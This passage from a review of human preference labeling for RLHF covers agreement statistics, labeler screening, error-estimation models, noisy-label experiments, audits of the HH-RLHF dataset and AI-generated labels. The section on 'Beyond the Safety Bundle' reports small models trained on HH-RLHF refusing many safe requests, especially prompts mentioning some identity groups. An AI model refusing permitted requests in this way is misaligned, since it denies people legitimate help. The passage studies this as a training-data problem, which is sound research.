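The same kind of error can affect training. If one of the two labelers was wrong in each of the 391 disagreements, a single label was wrong about 0.2% of the time. The training data for the first version contained 166,210 passages, 89% of which had only one label. At a 0.2% error rate, nearly 300 of those labels would be wrong, and probably more, because the training data contained a larger share of injuries. That many scattered mistakes would hardly matter in a project that compares summaries, but here a few injuries marked as safe could train the classifier to miss the same rare kind of injury that the researchers were trying to catch.

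Redwood Research's approach assumed that people could reliably recognize a catastrophe in any example they checked during training. In its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Redwood described its original goal as a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. It did not reach that goal, and the clear miss about Alex shows that label errors were not the only reason. But even a perfect classifier would have been hard to recognize, because the test needed about 200,000 labels to find two or three failures, most of them debatable.

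### Detailed instructions or labelers' own judgment

The three teams' methods were more similar than they appear from their descriptions. Anthropic gave its labelers worked examples, DeepMind also asked its labelers which response they liked best, and Redwood's definition of an injury depended on the most natural reading of a sentence. Each team had to decide how much to specify in advance and how much to leave to the labelers.

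Detailed instructions make the most sense when a team can name what it wants and mistakes have serious consequences. They let the team tell a careless answer from a difference of opinion and see which problems lack data. They can also let the team change its priorities after the labels are collected. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness and harmlessness first during evaluation, but a single ranking cannot be reweighted afterwards. If labelers answer a separate question about each rule, researchers can give some rules more weight later without collecting the labels again. Detailed instructions also let outsiders examine the choices a team is responsible for, because anyone can read DeepMind's 23 rules and object to them.

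The best argument for leaving more to labelers is that researchers don't know everything they want. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to ask for but hard to write down. Labelers with more freedom also produce more varied data. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, and when they later sorted some of the conversations into 20 categories of harm, many ended up under "Other". Yet none of the labelers tried to get the model to write harmful computer code, which the researchers could have suggested in one sentence. The researchers admitted that they didn't know how to balance freedom with specific instructions.

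Glaese and colleagues thought that nobody could keep more than a handful of rules in mind at once. With hundreds of rules, a team would need either many more labels or a way to choose which rules to check in each conversation, and the team could easily leave out the one that mattered.

Neither approach removes systematic error. Labelers who follow their own judgment may all skip the same tedious check, as Anthropic's did with web links, and those given detailed instructions will all repeat any mistake in them. The skipped link checks also show that writing a rule down isn't enough if labelers have no time or reason to follow it.

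The evidence, mainly DeepMind's comparison, favors asking labelers specific questions about problems a team already knows about. The evidence is weaker for overall quality because none of the three teams reported training the same assistant twice, once on labels from closely instructed people and once on labels from people using their own judgment. A team that relies on rules can still ask some labelers to look for anything harmful, as DeepMind did, and use what they find to write new rules.

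## The statistics of agreement and screening

Agreement rates depend on the questions as well as the labelers. Anthropic's labelers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time, while Redwood's agreed with each other on more than 99% of ordinary passages. But Redwood's question was easier and nearly always had the same answer. Some arithmetic helps show what such rates imply about the labels and how well a short test can pick out good labelers.

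### Correcting for chance

The scale that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement comes from a simple formula:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Researcher–labeler agreement on Reddit summaries in 2019 was 38% with four options. Corrected for chance, that is (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.17. The 2020 figure of 77%, with two options, becomes (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.54.

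This assumes that people who guess pick every option equally often, which is reasonable if the outputs appear in random order but wrong when one answer is much more common. Few of Redwood's passages contained an injury, so chance alone would produce 95% agreement, and the labelers' 99.6% agreement becomes 0.92 after correcting for chance. That is still far above the rates for labelers in the other projects.

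Careful work can get a low score on such a task. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the example of two people who are each right 90% of the time when one answer is correct in 95% of cases. The paper reports a corrected agreement of −0.05, but this calculation uses the 90% accuracy as if it were the agreement rate. If the two people make independent mistakes, they agree 82% of the time and score 0.25, which is still low for people who are right so often.

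Even after correction for chance, the 2019 and 2020 figures are not strictly comparable, because a labeler with four options has more ways to miss the best one. If one summary has a reward one point higher than another, and labelers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, two labelers will agree 61% of the time, or 0.21 after correction. With two more summaries as weak as the second, they will agree only 32% of the time, or 0.09 after correction.

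The 2020 team also left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, whereas labelers in 2019 had to pick one of the four summaries. Dropping such toss-ups raises agreement without making anyone more careful. If one comparison in five is a toss-up, labelers who agree 72% of the time overall will agree about 78% of the time on the rest. The two studies also used summaries from different models.

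Comparing labelers with researchers on the same project is safer. In 2019, the corrected agreement rate was 0.17 between researchers and labelers but 0.48 between two researchers. In 2020, the rates were 0.54 and 0.46, respectively.

### What 72% agreement implies about accuracy

Two people agree when both are right, but also when both make the same mistake. If each picks the better of two outputs with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

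p² + (1 − p)²

The 2020 labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. An accuracy of 17% would produce the same agreement, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether labelers are usually right or usually wrong.

Under the same model, the majority vote of three labelers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%. If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority should agree with the researcher 78% of the time, which is close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed.

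Agreement rises by only about six points in this calculation, while accuracy rises by nine, because the researcher makes mistakes too. Even a perfect labeler would agree with this researcher only 83% of the time. A team that treats its own answers as the truth will therefore underestimate its best labelers. Walter and Irwig describe the same problem in medicine, where assuming that a senior clinician never errs biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

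The model also supports the 2020 team's decision to collect only one label for most comparisons. Passonneau and Carpenter measure the value of a label, in bits, by how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer. One bit settles a question whose two answers seemed equally likely. A label that is right 83% of the time is worth about 0.35 bits. Three such labels are worth 0.69 bits on a single comparison but 1.04 bits on three different ones.

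The match between the predicted 78% and the observed 77% is weak evidence for the model, because its assumptions are partly false. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. If labelers are right 95% of the time on half of the comparisons and 63% on the other half, they still agree with each other 72% of the time. But their average accuracy is then only 79%, and the majority of three labelers is right 84% of the time, not 92% as the model predicts. That majority would agree with a researcher 75% of the time. The observed 77% lies between the predictions of 75% and 78%, and the team published no margin of error for it.

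The same calculation casts doubt on one result from 2020, in which labelers agreed with researchers more often (77%) than researchers agreed with each other (73%). If both figures were exact, labelers would have had to agree with each other at least 82% of the time on those comparisons. They agreed 72% of the time on the training data, though that included other kinds of comparisons. Some of the four-point gap is therefore probably due to chance.

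### Random and systematic error

Averaging helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose summary A paraphrases a post, summary B copies from it, and 70% of careful labelers prefer A. If 20% of all labels flip at random, A's share becomes

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62

A reward model fitted to these labels would score A 0.49 points above B, down from 0.85 without the flips. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would still multiply the odds in A's favor by more than 100.

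Now suppose that 40% of the labels come from people who always choose the copied summary. Only the other 60% can go to A, so its share becomes

0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42

With the shortcut, the reward model learns to prefer B, and more labels make this worse. A single label favors A 42% of the time, but a majority of 101 labels favors A only about 5% of the time. With random flips, a single label favors A 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 labels favors A 99% of the time.

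Even an uncommon shortcut can reverse a close comparison. If 70% of careful labelers prefer A and the shortcut always picks B, B wins once the shortcut accounts for more than about 29% of the labels. If only 55% prefer A, the threshold is about 9%. Random flips would have to affect more than half of the labels to reverse either comparison.

Agreement among labelers can rise as their labels get worse. If careful labelers prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, two of them will agree 58% of the time. If 80% of the labels come from people who always pick B because it is the copy, B wins 86% of the time and agreement rises to 76%. A researcher who judges like the careful labelers would agree with this group only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Passonneau and Carpenter saw a milder case in a project that labeled names in text, where people tended to miss the same hard-to-spot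 names.

Comparing agreement within and between groups can expose a shared error. If labelers and researchers want the same thing and differ only in how consistently they choose it, the corrected agreement between them should be

√(corrected agreement among labelers × corrected agreement among researchers)

This holds even if some questions are harder than others, as long as the same questions are hard for both groups. If the groups want different things, the agreement rate between them falls below this figure.

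In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues measured all three rates on two tasks. On sentiment, the formula predicts that a researcher and a labeler will agree 47% of the time, and they agreed 44 ± 5% of the time. On Reddit summaries, it predicts 52%, but they agreed 38 ± 5% of the time. This 14-point shortfall is harder to attribute to chance than the eight-point gap between the two rates for labelers on Reddit, so it strengthens the case that labelers judging summaries shared a preference the researchers didn't have. The evidence still comes from only 100 questions and two researchers, and it assumes that the figures in the paper's appendix are the correct ones. The test also can't show whether the preference was for copying or for something else.

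### What a 20-question test can tell

On a screening test with 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses would have a 2% chance of passing. A labeler who agrees with the researchers 73% of the time, the average rate in the 2020 project, would pass only 54% of the time, so the team would reject nearly half of the people it wants to hire.

The table gives the chance of passing each of four tests, including this one. Each row is for a labeler with a different long-run rate of agreement with the researchers.

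| Agreement with researchers | 20 questions, pass at 15 | 20 questions, pass at 13 | 100 questions, pass at 62 | 100 questions, pass at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| 65% | 25% | 60% | 77% | 2% |
| 73% | 54% | 85% | 99% | 37% |
| 85% | 93% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Lowering the pass mark to 13 keeps more good labelers but lets in more guessers. A longer test can keep more good labelers and let in fewer guessers, but at the pace of the 2020 project, 100 comparisons would take each candidate between 3 and 15 hours. A longer test also helps only if the pass mark is well chosen. If the mark is 75%, a labeler whose true rate is 73% is less likely to pass with 100 questions than with 20, because luck affects the score less on a longer test. InstructGPT's soft cutoff for rankings was also 75%.

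A strict test may still be a good choice when there are plenty of applicants. If half of them guess and the other half would agree with the researchers 73% of the time, a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15 will mostly pass the second group. They will make up 96% of those who pass. However, the test will also reject some good applicants, and the team will have to find and pay more candidates.

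Separating good labelers from mediocre ones is much harder. Someone with a true rate of 65% passes the 20-question test a quarter of the time. Even with 100 questions, a score of 80% is consistent with true rates from about 72% to 88%. Passonneau and Carpenter report 74% to 86% for the same score, a narrower range than the standard formula gives.

No pass mark protects against a shortcut that works on the test. If the copied summary has an 80% chance of being the correct answer to each question, a labeler who always picks it passes the test 80% of the time, while an honest labeler with a 73% chance of answering each question correctly passes 54% of the time.

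Theories of screening that treat bad labeling as noise can miss labelers who are bad in a consistent way. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies benchmark questions, which it calls golden questions. In one of its models, a labeler is either fully committed or choosing at random. Another multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number that is 1 for an ideal labeler and 0 for someone who guesses. Both describe careless labelers well, but neither covers someone who reliably picks the longest or most heavily copied option.

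### Estimating errors without an answer key

Benchmark questions require someone to decide the right answers in advance. A method from medical statistics instead estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement among many people, so nobody needs to know the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) described it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their data included anesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery, on a four-point scale.

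The method gives every labeler an error table, which lists the probability of each possible label for each true answer. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current error tables, estimate how likely each answer is to be the true one for every question. A majority vote can provide the first estimates.
2. Using those estimates, recalculate each labeler's error table and how common each true answer is.

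The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. For a question with true answer k, the first step calculates

P(k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is how common answer k is overall, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that the first labeler gives the label y₁ when k is true. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which this overturns a majority vote. Answer A is correct for 20% of questions and answer B for 80%. Two labelers choose A and a third chooses B.

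| Labeler | Chooses A when A is correct | Chooses A when B is correct | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | A |
| Second | 65% | 30% | A |
| Third | 90% | 20% | B |

The calculation for A is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. For B it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. Scaling the two results to sum to 1 gives B an 89% chance of being correct. This is partly because B is more common. If both answers were equally common, B would still have a 66% chance, since the first two labelers often choose A by mistake, while the third rarely misses A when it is correct.

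A labeler who chooses A 90% of the time regardless of the truth has no effect on the result. But a biased labeler can provide useful information. If someone nearly always prefers copied summaries, their rare choice of a paraphrase is strong evidence that the paraphrase is better. Giving all of that person's votes less weight would waste this evidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on the meanings of 45 English words. On Mechanical Turk, 228 people labeled sentences with dictionary meanings, and most sentences received 20 to 25 labels. For 42 of the 45 words, the method gave one meaning a probability of at least 99% in at least four fifths of the sentences, even though trained students had often disagreed about these words. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels, even though most sentences had only one student's label. But the method assumes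 that labelers make errors independently, so it can give a 99% probability to a mistake that most of them share. The study also had no separate record of the true meanings to check the method's answers against.

An alignment team would find the method harder to apply because it requires several people to answer the same questions, and the 2019 and 2020 projects did this for only a small part of their data. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes versions that need less overlap. One assumes that all labelers have the same error table, which is close to the assumption behind the 83% figure for 2020. A compromise estimates a separate table for each labeler but pulls it toward the group's average, so a labeler with few shared questions doesn't get an extreme score by luck.

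The team would also have to choose its categories carefully. If the only answers are "left" and "right", and the software places summaries at random, the team could use an error table to detect a labeler who favors the left side of the screen, but not one who favors copying. To detect a preference for copying, it would have to record whether each labeler chose the copied summary or the other one.

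Another version, GLAD, allows questions to differ in difficulty. In the form given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the chance that a labeler is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeler's ability and β here is how easy the question is. A labeler with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. Mistakes on hard questions then count less against a labeler, which addresses one weakness of the simple voting model.

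None of these versions can find the right answers if most labelers make the same mistake. If most of them favor copied summaries, the method will treat the copy as the right answer and give the careful minority high error rates. Knowing the right answers for some items can help. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, fixes the answers for a trusted subset of its data and uses them to set each labeler's starting error table. A team training a language model could use its researchers' comparisons in the same way, though it would inherit the researchers' mistakes.

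### When disagreement is not a mistake

The methods so far assume that every comparison has a right answer. In the word study, students and Mechanical Turk labelers often chose different meanings for "meet". The students chose "fill or meet a want or need", while the most common choice on Mechanical Turk was "satisfy a condition or restriction". A later edition of the dictionary dropped the second of these meanings. The labelers probably understood the sentences well enough, but the options overlapped.

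People can also disagree because they want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can come from ambiguity, interpretation or differing values, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping each labeler's answers rather than merging them. After merging, training may reward a model as much for taking a firm position on a question that divided labelers as on one where nearly all agreed.

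Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models instead of one. If 70% of labelers prefer a brief answer and 30% prefer a detailed one, then seven out of ten reward models should score the brief answer higher. Each reward model produces its own policy. A single reward model could also learn the 70–30 split, but a policy trained hard against it would give nearly everyone the brief answer. The method doesn't require tracking who gave which label or sorting people into groups. Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward models can represent a wide range of preferences, and their practical version matched labelers' splits more closely.

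Matching the split is desirable only if the split reflects what people want. If 40% of labels come from people who look only for copied sentences, this method would preserve that shortcut in some of its reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also raises the possibility that some labelers have no real preference and make one up when asked, influenced by the question's wording. Their answers are neither factual mistakes nor evidence of different values, so training a separate policy for these preferences would serve nobody.

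Asking the same person twice can help tell these cases apart. Suppose 70% of people always prefer brief answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, but everyone will repeat their own answer. If instead each person has a 70% chance of picking the brief answer every time, two people will still agree 58% of the time, but each person will repeat their own answer only 58% of the time. One of the anesthetists in Dawid and Skene's data rated the same patients' forms three times, several weeks apart. Stiennon and colleagues reported how often different people agreed, but not how often one person gave the same answer twice.

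A labeler who always picks the copied summary will also repeat that choice. To tell whether a consistent choice reflects a shortcut or a value, researchers would have to ask labelers for their reasons, or change the summaries so that the shortcut and the stated reason lead to different choices.

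## Experiments that vary the quality or source of labels

Researchers can expose a labeler's shortcut by changing the feature it depends on while keeping the task the same. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this with confident wording in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of labelers then rated the quality of each output, and another marked its errors. Because the change in tone might also affect how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

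Labelers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the output sounded assertive. Labelers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledged that their checks were not strictly neutral, so these comparisons are approximate.

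Inattention does not explain the result. Earlier in the study, the researchers mixed in outputs that a model had written for a different request, and labelers rated them below the real answer more than 97% of the time. But labelers also marked these outputs as having more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on the request. They apparently let their overall impression influence their ratings of specific flaws. Researchers would not detect this with benchmark questions that only identify careless labelers.

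Factual errors also had a fairly small effect on ratings of overall quality. Across 900 outputs, a refusal to answer lowered the rating most, and a factual error lowered it much less. The true effect of factual errors may be larger, because the labelers who marked them missed some. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which influenced the other. Hosking and colleagues thought that trained and well-motivated labelers might do better, but they did not test this.

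### How much random error training can tolerate

Random mistakes are easier to study because a program can add them in exact amounts. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and helpful conversations. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters generated pairs of outputs, and a program labeled them with error rates from 5% to 50%.

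They trained the policy with direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method from 2023 that needs no separate reward model. For each comparison, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

Training makes the chosen output, y_w, more likely than it was under the original model, and the rejected output, y_l, less likely.

Gao and colleagues measured how often the "true" reward model preferred the trained policy's outputs to the original model's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 points of label error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little with 45% of the labels wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse.

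Arithmetic helps explain why the damage speeds up. If a share ε of labels flip at random, the better output's lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and detecting it equally clearly takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That multiple is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Collecting more labels is therefore practical when random error is modest but very expensive once the rate passes 40%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis by Im and Li, which found that moderate error rates need not prevent learning if the data is well structured.

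The experiment compared three kinds of error. One flipped every label with the same probability, one made more mistakes on close pairs, and one added random error to each output's score. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage. The researchers also tried dropping every pair for which the true scores implied less than an 80% chance of a clear preference. This removed more than half of the data but improved results for the two kinds of error that fell mostly on close pairs. It did not help with uniform flips, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. A 99% threshold left too little data and made results worse.

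Access to the true scores, which teams outside a simulation don't have, may be one reason filtering worked here when discarding doubtful labels had failed in 2020. None of the three kinds of error was systematic, so the finding that the kind of error hardly matters doesn't extend to labelers' shared preference for long or confident outputs.

### Easy and difficult comparisons

For *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Gooding and Mansoor selected from labels that OpenAI had already collected for its 2020 summarization project, rather than adding errors to labels. They used only comparisons that several labelers had judged. In one, 22 labelers split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip. In another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

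The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had high agreement, one had low agreement, one deliberately mixed levels of agreement, and one was selected at random. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set. On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the mixture was the most accurate, and the model trained on the low-agreement set was by far the least accurate.

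They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations at the same point in training. A correlation of 1 means the model ranked summaries in the same order as the experts, and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
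| Low agreement | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mixture | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Gooding and Mansoor concluded that teams should not simply maximize agreement, since easy comparisons may teach a model only superficial signs of quality. The table partly supports this, because the mixture did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. But the mixture did worst on factual consistency, so a team worried about invented facts might reasonably prefer the high-agreement set.

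The experiment gives weaker evidence for deliberately mixing comparisons than against using only low-agreement ones. Few comparisons had labels from several people, so the random set ended up with nearly the same range of agreement as the mixture and performed almost as well. The low-agreement set had both close pairs and unreliable labels, since the recorded choice is effectively random when labelers split 11 to 11. The experiment therefore can't show how useful difficult comparisons would be with reliable labels. The researchers also judged the final policies only by ROUGE, the crude measure of word overlap.

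### Repairing Anthropic's public dataset

Anthropic published the comparisons from its 2022 assistant project as the HH-RLHF dataset. Estimates of how many of its labels are wrong vary with the definition of an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists 38.97% of its labels as noisy, compared with 3.58% for HelpSteer, which NVIDIA collected from closely managed labelers. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and rating formats, so closer management may explain only part of the gap.

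Labelers probably make outright mistakes on fewer than 40% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with labelers on 37% of the comparisons they checked, which is the rate to expect if researchers and labelers were each independently wrong about 25% of the time.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged how far each model's score for the chosen response exceeded its score for the rejected one. For about 25% of the comparisons, the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average, even though they had trained on the labeler's choice. On separate validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest averages, 54% of those with averages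 near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest averages.

The researchers then sorted the training data by this average and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful. This is partly a result of the sorting, because labels selected for contradicting the general pattern will teach a model the opposite.

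Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one fails if most labelers share a mistake. If most had rewarded polished but false answers, flipping would have reversed the choices of the careful minority.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to be more selective. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each comparison instead of assuming one rate for the whole dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) deletes only logical contradictions and keeps honest disagreement by training the reward model to predict a range of possible scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends excluding labelers who answer inconsistently and individual responses to questions whose wording sways people. It also suggests rewriting the questions in light of these problems and collecting new labels. *PORT* (2026) instead changes the weight of individual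 tokens, because filtering can throw out a whole comparison when only a few words are at fault.

#### A recent audit and its small gain

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a 2026 paper from Google, Song, Watson and colleagues looked for labels in HH-RLHF that conflicted with those on similar comparisons. They showed a language model one comparison as an example and measured how this changed the probability it gave the labeler's choice on another. They flagged a label if such examples made it much less likely, or if the model already gave it a very low probability without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the 8,500 most suspicious comparisons, about 5% of the dataset, each alongside the similar comparison that conflicted with it most.

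Gemini judged the label to be wrong in 32% of the flagged comparisons, compared with 15% of comparisons chosen at random. It identified 3,873 flawed comparisons in total, including some in which the labeler had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. The researchers flipped 2,890 labels, deleted 974 comparisons and trained a model with 9 billion parameters on the repaired data. The model's accuracy in predicting labelers' choices on the test data rose from 68.45% to 68.96%.

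The gain may be this small because a few thousand errors hardly matter among 160,800 comparisons, or because most of the errors remained. If Gemini's 15% rate for random comparisons is right, the dataset contained about 24,000 flawed ones, and the audit fixed only a sixth of them. The researchers trained each version from scratch only once, but five shorter repeats from a shared starting point also favored the repaired data, most clearly on test comparisons whose labels Gemini had corrected.

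Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, a later NVIDIA dataset in which labelers graded responses from 0 to 4. They looked for top-rated responses that had the same flaw as a similar response with a low grade. Gemini confirmed 18 of the 70 pairs they flagged, compared with 4 of 70 random control pairs. The flaws included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. Because they searched for suspicious cases, their results can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, but they suggest that close management does not stop labelers from rewarding well-written errors.

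#### Correct choices between two bad responses

A response can be correctly labeled as the more harmless of two and still be a poor example to learn from. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 responses that HH-RLHF labels this way. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused a harmful request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and labelers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher read each conversation, so the exact shares depend on individual judgment.

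The researchers then used DPO to train three small models. Models trained on helpfulness data alone almost never refused a safe request. Those trained on the full dataset refused between 16% and 34% of safe requests, and between 44% and 63% of unsafe ones. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also count apologies from a model that failed to understand the question.

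The trained version of GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words for some religious and ethnic groups appeared more often in the harmlessness data, where labelers had been trying to provoke bad behavior. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe requests fell for two of the three models and rose slightly for the third.

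The labelers' choices were reasonable, so more accurate labelers would not have fixed this. The training data needed better responses to choose from, a wider range of requests that mentioned these groups, and some way to record that both options were bad. Chehbouni and colleagues used older models with little previous safety training to see the effect of the data, so their refusal rates don't describe current assistants.

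### Replacing labelers with AI models

AI labels became an alternative to this kind of data within months of its release. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments. Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of principles, and the model chose which of two responses followed them better. The resulting assistant did well, but the project did not directly compare AI labels with human ones.

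Lee, Phatale and colleagues made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's conversations. Google's PaLM 2 model read each pair, explained its reasoning and gave a probability that each output was better. The order of the outputs influenced its answer, so the researchers asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the answers. They trained one set of policies with the AI labels and another with the original human labels. The table shows how people judged the results.

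| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people chose the AI-trained policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful responses 52% of the time.

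#### The case for AI labels

The summarization result is the most impressive, because the human labels came from OpenAI's carefully trained and supervised 2020 workforce. PaLM 2's labels were just as useful for training, and Lee and colleagues estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much. The AI labeler also didn't need to be larger than the policy. When both were the same size, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

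AI labels also remove the delay that made online collection so difficult in 2019. In another experiment, the AI model scored each output directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and to those from a policy trained with a reward model and an AI labeler of the same size 60% of the time. An AI labeler can apply a new rule to a whole dataset at once and spares people from reading upsetting text.

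The models have improved a great deal since then. PaLM 2's developers judged its labels by how often they matched human labels. In the 2026 audit, Google's researchers used Gemini to find mistakes in the human labels.

#### What AI labels inherit

People still decide what the AI labeler should reward. Lee and colleagues tested different instructions and examples for each task, then kept those whose labels most often matched human labels on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons. This takes far less human labeling than a full dataset, but the AI labels still depend on the choices people made in those samples and instructions. If the instructions don't discourage copying, as the 2019 instructions didn't, the omission may affect every AI label.

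A single model's mistakes also don't average out the way a crowd's can. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was much less accurate at labeling answers to math and multiple-choice questions than answers to open questions. Labeling the difficult types in several stages raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and increased the cost per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Models are far better at math now, so the size of that gap is out of date, but it is still useful to check a model's labeling accuracy separately for each type of task.

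Current models also disagree about which human labels are wrong. Song and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick review suspicious comparisons from HH-RLHF's test data. Any two models agreed on 60% to 68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini found 191 errors, but the other two confirmed only 38 of them. The models differed mainly in how strict they were. A team that uses one model as its labeler is therefore also choosing how strictly to judge, much as it does when it hires people.

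On harmlessness, AI labels beat the human labels in HH-RLHF, but they might not beat labels from well-instructed people. The HH-RLHF labelers had no definition of harm and often chose between two bad responses. On summaries and helpfulness, the final test was which outputs people preferred, so the evaluators could have missed a fault that appealed to both them and the AI labeler.

Overall, the evidence supports using AI models for most routine comparisons if people write the rules and regularly check samples of each kind of task. The evidence is weaker for tasks without reliable human judgments to check against.

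#### Sending only some comparisons to people

Many proposals divide the work so that people judge only what is difficult for AI models. Gooding and Mansoor suggested generating and labeling easy comparisons automatically, which would leave labelers more time for close ones. *RLTHF* (2025) develops a version of this that uses a reward model's scores to help identify the comparisons most worth sending to people.

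*RLTHF* used existing labels from HH-RLHF and the 2020 summarization project instead of hiring new labelers. A reward model first flipped 25% of the labels in the first set and 20% in the second. In a separate test, policies trained on the revised labels did better than policies trained on the originals. Every experiment then treated the revised labels as the right answers. The results therefore show how well the method recovers a cleaned-up version of old labels. They are weaker evidence about how well people would label if a team sent them only the difficult cases, because people may make more mistakes on those than on the usual mixture.

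For math and similar tasks, developers can avoid comparisons by rewarding a model when its final answer matches a recorded one. But the recorded answers are also labels, and when one is wrong, training rewards the model every time it gives that wrong answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes errors in the recorded answers from errors in the program that checks them. It describes checker errors as often fixable by engineers and wrong recorded answers as a persistent bottleneck.

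## Surveys, studies and reporting on the labeling workforce

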